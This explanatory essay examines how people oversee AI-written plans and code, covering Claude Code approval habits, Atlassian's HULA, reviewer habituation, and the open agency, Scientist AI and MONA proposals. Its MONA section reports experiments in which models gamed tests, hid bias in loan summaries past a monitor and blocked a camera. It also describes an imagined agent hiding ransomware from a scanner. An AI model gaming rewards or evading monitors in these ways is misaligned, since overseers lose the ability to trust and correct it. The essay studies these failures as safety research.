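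As users gain experience, they more often let Claude Code run without any manual approval. According to The Decoder, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

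That interpretation is reasonable and has some support, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But interrupting protects a user only if she is watching. Automatic approval also weakens the claim about stopping, because work continues unless she notices a problem in time. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. In Claude Code, users make part of that choice through their settings.

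A model can now also approve an agent's actions in place of a person. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions since August 2026, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. When both the agent and its approver are models, the user may see only her request and the finished work.

### Approving the plan before any code exists

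The software company Atlassian built HULA, a system that puts the human check earlier. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) describes how Atlassian's own engineers used it on tasks from Jira, the company's tool for tracking work. An engineer picks a task, and a model lists files that may be relevant, which the engineer can correct. The model then drafts a plan of what to change in each file, with steps such as "add tests for the add_subfigure method". The engineer can edit the plan, or give instructions and have the model write a new one.

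Once she approves the plan, another model call writes the code and revises it until automatic checks pass or the attempts run out. She then reviews the code and, if satisfied, opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. Her colleagues review the pull request as usual. HULA is thus a bounded design with a model-written plan and a human decision between its main stages.

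| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer gave HULA a task | 663 | – |
| Model produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| Model produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merged the changes | 56 | 59% |

Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. Most of the others were dropped after the engineers had seen the code. They risked little by approving a doubtful plan, because they could look at the code and reject it. The 82% is therefore a poor measure of how much they trusted the plans. This pattern fits the currency task in the earlier user study, where people noticed the missing trade more often from the result than from the plan.

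Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* summarises a survey of 109 of the company's engineers. In it, 62% agreed that HULA's plans identified the right files, but only 36% felt that the plan matched the approach they would have taken. If the survey is representative, engineers approved many plans that they would not have written, even though they were skilled and working on their own code. That need not be a mistake, because a task may have several good solutions.

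The planner may have been limited mainly by missing information. In a test without human help, it found an average of 86% of the relevant files for SWE-bench tasks, but only 30% for 369 past tasks at Atlassian. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observed that Atlassian's task descriptions tended to be shorter. Engineers at a company can leave out details their colleagues already know, which gives a human planner an advantage that no public benchmark measures. The planner also used 2024 models, and a newer one would probably find more by searching the code.

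### Reviewing the finished code

Outside researchers have studied the last human check, the review of pull requests on GitHub. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Many of the other reviews contained only comments. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

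A general rise in leniency does not explain the pattern, because the approval rate for pull requests by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June. The agents' pull requests were not getting smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

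Better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and all four agents they compared received updates that year. They found that approval was more closely associated with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which is some evidence against better agents as the explanation. But each reviewer's count rises over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

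*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools and found that agents start the work but people keep the authority to merge it. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 288 of 364 merged pull requests (79.1%) showed no round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. People had visibly shaped 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot, but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. These counts don't show whether a developer may have steered the agent before the pull request existed, or read the pull request closely and found nothing wrong.

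### Choosing the next step in research

Anthropic's researchers let Claude decide much of how to do their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. It also compares Claude's planning with that of skilled people in real work, which few studies have done.

Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where a researcher had chosen a direction that sent the session off course. Anthropic then gave Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these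 comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, so the 64% figure does not estimate how often Claude plans better than they do. The judge also had information about what was wrong with the human choice but had to predict the result of Claude's. Anthropic acknowledges the selection and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. In that test, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

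A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Let *q* be the share of all next steps that resemble the first set, and suppose that the rest resemble the second. If the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would win more than half of all comparisons only if

$$0.64\,q+0.20\,(1-q)>0.5$$

which requires *q* to be above about 68%. Researchers would have to be going astray about two-thirds of the time. Real sessions also contain many steps that are neither mistakes nor especially strong, so this is only a guide. The results make Claude look more useful as a second opinion when a project is stuck than as a replacement for the researcher's plan.

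Claude did much better on a problem with a clear score. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed all of their own experiments. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the score overstates how useful it was.

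People need to know whether their oversight of this work is keeping up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that companies and outsiders could track, including how researchers spend their time, which permissions AI systems have, and how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. They also propose reviewing how effective past oversight was, which would test approval much more directly than an approval rate, but they expect this to take the most effort. In one published result of this kind, Anthropic found that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This shows what a model could add to the company's earlier checks, but not how many of a model's mistakes the company's human reviewers catch.

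## Three designs meant to keep model-written plans safe: open agency, Scientist AI and MONA

Models already write many of the plans that people approve, and people are not very good at catching the flaws. Three proposals accept this and look for protection elsewhere. In 2023, Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, suggested having several models write competing plans while others look for faults in them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own that can also check the actions of other systems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed what developers reward a planner for. (MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.)

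| | Open agency | Scientist AI | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | Several models, in competition | A model or program outside the predictor | The model, one step at a time |
| What developers train for | Left open; Drexler had text predictors in mind | Accurate probabilities (the predictor only) | Each step's immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of its promise |
| What the human sees | Rival plans and critics' comparisons | Estimated chances of success and harm, with reasons | Each step, if a human is the overseer in training |
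| What limits execution | Narrow tasks with budgets and deadlines | A guardrail that blocks risky outputs | Nothing in the method itself |
| Evidence so far | Argument | Argument and a conditional proof | Three small experiments |

The espresso firm's restructuring is a useful test for all three designs. Closing the repair workshops raises profit for five years and angers customers in the sixth.

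### Competing planners and critics

Drexler starts from the way people already use language models. They ask for several answers and throw most of them away. He would organise large projects along the same lines, and the restructuring might go like this:

1. The board writes a request with the goal, the budget and any limits, and several models each write plans.
2. Other models compare the plans, perhaps one on cost, one on legal risk and one on what customers would lose.
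3. The board picks a plan with the help of these comparisons, or changes the request and starts again.
4. Separate systems carry out bounded tasks, such as renegotiating one lease by a set date. Others monitor the results, and the board revises the plan.

The critic responsible for customers could point out the trouble in year six even though the board asked about only five years.

Drexler contrasts this with a "unitary agent", which holds its goals and plans internally and carries them out. In an open agency the goal is part of a prompt, so the board can change it by writing a new prompt. The plans have to be readable at least by the systems that execute them, and Drexler considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. He divides the roles among the models but doesn't require the models to be weak. He has no objection to single agents for fast, narrow work such as driving.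 His model is meant for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

He also described the language models of the time as text predictors that do not seek goals. He expected the division of roles to limit the damage if later training left a model somewhat misaligned. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so the division of roles now has to provide more of the protection than it did in 2023.

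How much it can provide depends on whether the critics fail in different ways. Suppose each of five critics misses a fifth of all serious flaws. If they miss them independently, all five overlook about one flaw in 3,000. But if half of each critic's misses are flaws that none of the five can see, all five overlook at least one in ten, and a sixth critic with the same blind spot won't catch those flaws either. These numbers are invented, but models trained on much the same text probably share some blind spots. The planners have the same problem if all of their plans close the workshops.

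Collusion is a separate worry because it would require planners and critics to coordinate. A commenter defending Drexler's proposal suggested putting each question to 10 or 20 models that cannot see one another's answers, so that a model that lied would leave a record disagreeing with the rest. The commenter estimated that this would take 10 to 20 times as much computing. It's a sensible defence against coordination, but it doesn't protect against mistakes the models share. The commenter also expected rational systems to give nearly identical answers, which is a strange expectation for restructuring plans.

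Another commenter thought that human decisions would make an open agency too slow to compete, but was satisfied to learn that a model of the users' preferences could evaluate the plans. That removes the delay by taking the decision away from people. The same commenter worried that a system of well-behaved parts would still be under pressure, for example to obtain larger budgets. The reply was that people stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. This selects against deception that people catch, but it leaves the more persuasive planners in use, much as a workflow search keeps whatever scores best.

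Critics of Drexler's general approach have also argued that when the work is split up, either the parts are too limited to matter or one of them, most likely the planner, is capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. Drexler can answer that he assumed only that the parts check one another, not that they are weak. But this answer depends on the parts being independent, and he offers no experiment to show that they would be. His example is travel planning, where a model suggests trips, the user chooses one, and the bounded task is to make the reservations. People do use AI this way, but a bad hotel is much easier to spot than a bad restructuring. davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he now regards as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI.

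### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing Scientist AI with colleagues at the research organisation LawZero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces unintended goals to how developers train assistants. Training a model to please people makes it sensitive to the consequences of its own outputs. The Scientist AI predictor only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

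*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two main conditions on the predictor's training. One is to separate facts from claims. If a consultant once wrote that customers don't care about repairs, the training data would record only that the consultant wrote this. The predictor would then use all the evidence to judge whether customers care. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from absorbing the motives of the people who wrote its training text.

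The other condition is "consequence invariance", which means that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses a prediction. They also may not choose one version over another because its predictions led to better results after release. The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world in which a number moves up or down at each step, and the published prediction affects the direction. To steer the number to 5, a predictor would have to push it up from below 5 and down from above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this because it has to treat up and down as mirror images around zero. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether the real situation has a suitable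 symmetry, a question Bengio and colleagues leave open.

### Asking the predictor for a plan

The predictor returns probabilities, so something else has to write the plan. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, pair it with a generator that proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning. They don't require the generator to be trustworthy, because the predictor judges what it produces. A simple planning program could use the pair in this way:

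$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;Q\big(\text{profit target met}\mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q\big(H\mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big)\le \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is the set of plans from the generator, *Q* is the predictor's estimate, do(*a*) means that someone carries out plan *a*, and *H* is a harm people have named in advance. This is close to the tool Karnofsky described in 2012, with a safety limit added. The preference among plans is built into the program around the predictor, not the predictor itself.

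Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any agency to be implemented in code that people can read and audit, and they say their safety argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero says such extensions are part of its current research.

A user might also get a plan by asking what a brilliant consultant would recommend. The answer would then be a forecast of what an agent would write, and it could carry over that agent's aims. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking about agents' behaviour at all. The rule is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking how an expert chemist would make LSD, but it would also stop these users from getting plans this way.

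The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. Suppose *H* is "customers can no longer get their machines repaired" and α is 1. If releasing the restructuring plan raises the chance of *H* from 2% to 20%, Δ is about 2.5 and the board never sees the plan. If the chance rises only to 5%, Δ is about 0.95 and the system releases the plan.

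If the board had named bankruptcy as the harm, the guardrail would have let the workshops close. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of *H* very difficult, and say that a definition that withstood optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition will do, because it is used only in the guardrail, not to train the predictor.

That is reasonable for single questions, but less so for a program that searches through plans. Suppose the generator writes 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful, and the guardrail stops 99% of those. Ten harmful plans still get through. If harmful plans tend to be more profitable, the program may well choose one of those ten, even though nothing in the system was trying to deceive anyone.

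### What LawZero has proved

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the predictor alone. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one, meaning a predictor that would raise the odds of *H* too far even behind the guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained, randomly initialised predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. *C*_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

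Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because a serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and that the multiplier is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but neither number comes from the theorem or from a measurement. They concede that outsiders would struggle to check consequence invariance from a predictor's behaviour. They also specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a finished method for doing it.

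The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. For example, the restructuring could go wrong simply because nobody had recorded how much customers value repairs.

A more basic worry is that the predictor might have beliefs it does not report. A component called the Explainer proposes reasons in ordinary sentences, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, which makes a misleading chain of reasons harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues admit that this does not cover anything the predictor represents in a form that can't be put into sentences.

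### Is a plan safer than a feedback loop?

Two participants in an online discussion disagreed, though less than it first appeared, about whether people who ask a predictor for plans and follow them have built an agent anyway. One suggested that an oracle (a system that only answers questions) can take on some of the qualities of an agent when people carry out its plans. The other accepted that but rejected the stronger claim that an oracle is either useless or as much of an agent as anything else. In the second participant's view, a powerful agent is worrying because it adapts its outputs to whatever people do to stop it, whereas an oracle picks its answer because it is true, regardless of how the user will respond.

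The defender of oracles conceded that people can get agency from an oracle, either by asking it for a plan or by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. The defender thought the loop could easily become dangerous, as long-horizon reinforcement learning can, but was much less worried about asking for a plan. The other participant found this plausible but not certain, and gave the example of someone who asks an oracle for a robot's code and installs whatever comes back.

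The defender is probably right about a single plan. A written restructuring plan can't respond when the employees' council objects, although it may already include an answer to that objection, as Yudkowsky worried. But the distinction is weakest for jobs such as debugging a complex system, where the user has to ask for a new plan after every result. A person who does this fifty times and carries out each plan as written has recreated the feedback loop by hand, and the only protection left is her chance to refuse at each turn.

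### Rewarding a step before anyone sees its results

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its developers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation *s*ᵢ learns to choose the step *a*ᵢ that maximises its reward now plus its expected rewards later:

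$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

*T* is the last step, and γ is a number of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the step's immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step led to.

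Suppose the firm trains a planner on many restructurings. The planner first designs a customer survey and then proposes cuts, and its reward is the profit forecast plus the survey score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to survey only people who have just bought a machine, because they don't need repairs yet and closing the workshops won't lower the score. Under MONA, the reward for designing the survey depends only on how good the overseer thinks it is as a survey. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick, because training gives the planner no reason to prefer the lopsided survey as long as it looks no better than a fair one.

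### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings built to encourage hacks. In each setting, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training passed them.

In the programming task, a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned some reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and ten times as much weight went to passing them. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on separate tests that it had not written. Ten runs of each method gave the same picture. (The researchers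 had told the model to be a bad programmer, since it could otherwise solve most of the problems before training began.)

The loan task is closer to a plan that looks fair. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With one point for a match and minus one for a miss, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

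$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality gave it almost no penalties. It had learned to describe identical finances warmly for Welsh applicants and doubtfully for English ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

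On its own, one of these summaries would have looked like a reasonable assessment of a teacher's income and expenses. The bias shows only when the same application is compared under two nationalities, which an approver has no reason to do. This is the clearest evidence so far that training on outcomes can corrupt a step that looks harmless, though the setting was designed to produce the effect.

The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the game ended when a camera detected the first one falling in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Approval with a lot of random error could still produce the intended behaviour, but the agent then had to plan several steps ahead, and the longer its horizon, the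 more often it learned to block the camera.

A fourth setting, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce lasting collusion, but it didn't. The models tried several ways of signalling to each other, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to indicate a high limit, then returned to ordinary bidding.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested replacing the overseer's judgement of how promising a loan summary looked. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of a model, let the copy decide, and used the result as approval. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, so approval has to come from judging the step rather than trying it out.

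### The strategies that MONA gives up

A drawback of MONA is that a model won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played in 2016 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Experts thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

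How much this costs depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose approval equals the value *V* that an expert could expect to achieve from the situation after the step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect optimisation then yields a planner at least as good as the expert:

$$r^{A}(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{expert}}(s_{i+1})\big]\;\Rightarrow\;V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

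If the overseer had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible plan. It can therefore exceed human performance. MONA limits a planner to steps whose value the overseer can recognise, which is a looser limit than a human-written plan imposes, because people can recognise the value of many ideas they would never have had.

This limit still makes parity harder to reach. An agent trained on outcomes can keep any strategy that works, including ones nobody foresaw. That is an advantage where the reward is reliable, as with a proof that Lean checks, and a MONA planner would probably fall behind there. But some of the agent's lead consists of hacks when the reward is a poor measure of success. The loan model that exceeded 0.4 was worse at the job its developers had in mind, but anyone comparing the two systems by score alone would have picked it.

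For the restructuring, the board would lose any plan whose merits the overseer couldn't see in advance, perhaps an odd but excellent one such as giving machines away and charging for repairs. It would also be less likely to get a plan that succeeds by choosing the right people to survey. The board will not be able to tell from five years of profit figures which kind of plan it has missed.

### Long steps and persuasive ones

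MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to catch than multi-step ones, and advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

A complete restructuring plan handed over as one document is a single, very large step. Training would reward the planner for whatever the overseer liked when reading it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA model still has an incentive to influence its overseer. This is a substantial gap, given how often people in the currency study approved a plan with a missing trade. MONA protects the board better if the planner proposes one decision at a time and the overseer judges each before the next.

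MONA also doesn't restrict how people use the finished model. A firm could run a MONA-trained planner as an autonomous agent, with no pause between steps and nobody reading them. Much of the claim about training would still hold, but the firm could no longer claim that people can check the steps and stop the system between them. MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks, and in the grid experiment it even trained the camera trick out of agents that began with it. But it doesn't guarantee that a model is free of such hacks, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue some that its training doesn't directly encourage.

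### Pressure to train on outcomes

All three designs have to compete with systems that developers train with whatever methods work. Farquhar and colleagues don't dispute that this puts MONA at a disadvantage. They advise against using it on current systems, where they believe developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking, and present it as preparation for models whose plans people cannot evaluate. Drexler argues that on large projects, the drawbacks of merging planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would outweigh the savings. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle and argued that more computing power would make a Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, so safety and performance would not conflict.

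Their guardrail is the easiest of these ideas to adopt under competition, because a company can add it to an agent it already has. The guardrail then has to check plans from a planner trained on outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues warn against using such a monitor to train the planner. They imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, the developers train the agent to avoid the scanner's penalties, and the agent learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

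The loan experiment gives this warning less support than it appears to, because the monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

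A company could also combine the designs by training several planners with MONA and using a Scientist AI as one of the critics. This predictor would foresee more than a human overseer, but if it also supplied the approval during training, planners could be rewarded for tricks the overseer hadn't noticed. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement in which the overseer consults a prediction market. They point out that in the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it was there. A predictor could get the restructuring rewarded in the same way, by accurately forecasting five good years for a firm with no repair workshops.
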